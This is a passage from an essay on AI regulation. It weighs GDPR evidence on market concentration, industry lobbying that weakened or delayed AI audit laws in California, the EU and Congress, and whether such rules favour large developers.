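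Even the lower estimate of €330,000 is 3.3% of annual sales for a business that sells €10 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models can also take a larger share of a small company's sales. For a startup with annual sales of €50 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 30% of sales, while for a company with sales of €50 billion it is only 3%. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but an investor in the startup would still notice the maximum.

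The best parallel with measured rather than estimated effects is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU.

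Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the sum is 0.38. If the largest takes half of the smallest one's business, the sum rises to 0.46. Among the websites' suppliers, those owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

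Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. The law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that people would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run. This estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, the law's purpose.

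The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, even a student with one app, whereas SB 53's main duties apply to a few of the richest developers. The GDPR also limited the use of data that many small companies depended on, while the state AI laws mostly require documents. The EU's AI rules are more like the GDPR because they have no revenue threshold. They exempt some open-weight models from paperwork, but not those the law considers large enough to pose systemic risks. Mistral, which makes open-weight models and is much smaller than its American competitors, therefore has more to fear from the EU's rules than an American startup has from California's.

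Websites worried about breaking the GDPR may have dropped small suppliers because they trusted large ones more. Something similar could happen in the United States. An exemption saves a startup the cost of an independent audit, but a hospital choosing an AI model might still prefer a larger developer that has had one.

The GDPR also supports Carpenter and Moss's objection to inferring motives from results. Large American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken it, yet Google and Facebook gained market share when it took effect.

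### Weak laws and late ones

The moat theory explains the enacted laws less well than the view that the industry has mainly succeeded in keeping regulation weak or delaying it. California and New York both weakened their bills before passing them. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis lists several other California bills, on healthcare and on companion chatbots, whose early versions required audits. As of July 2026, none of California's attempts to require independent audits of AI had become law.

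In a letter about AB 1405, trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, along with others, argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both standards and qualified people. When SB 813 then offered a way to create standards, TechNet opposed it, saying that different rules in different states would make compliance harder. The Chamber would not accept the bill without amendments because it doubted that a seven-person commission could understand so many industries. Each objection is reasonable, and the final law did drop the commission. But a company can postpone audits indefinitely if it opposes them until there are qualified auditors and also opposes efforts to qualify auditors.

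The EU's delay is an even clearer case. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause and got most of it. The Commission explained the delay by pointing out, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

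The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, so Europe began enforcing rules on catastrophic risk while postponing rules that would protect people from discrimination. Gebru and Whittaker object to this order of priorities, but warnings about superintelligence probably had little to do with it, because the campaign for delay was about cost and competitiveness. From 2 December 2026, the same amending law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, so legislators had not lost interest in present harms.

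Congress had passed no binding law on frontier models by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft that would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors twice a year. It is the nearest thing to a compromise between the two companies' plans, but it remained a draft.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they want a federal law, but none has passed. That is a success for Leading the Future, whose spokesman had pointed out how few senators it takes to block one. But the lack of a law also saves OpenAI and Anthropic the cost of compulsory tests and leaves them free to release their models. Because they benefit in these ways, the lack of a law alone isn't enough to judge how hard they tried to get one.
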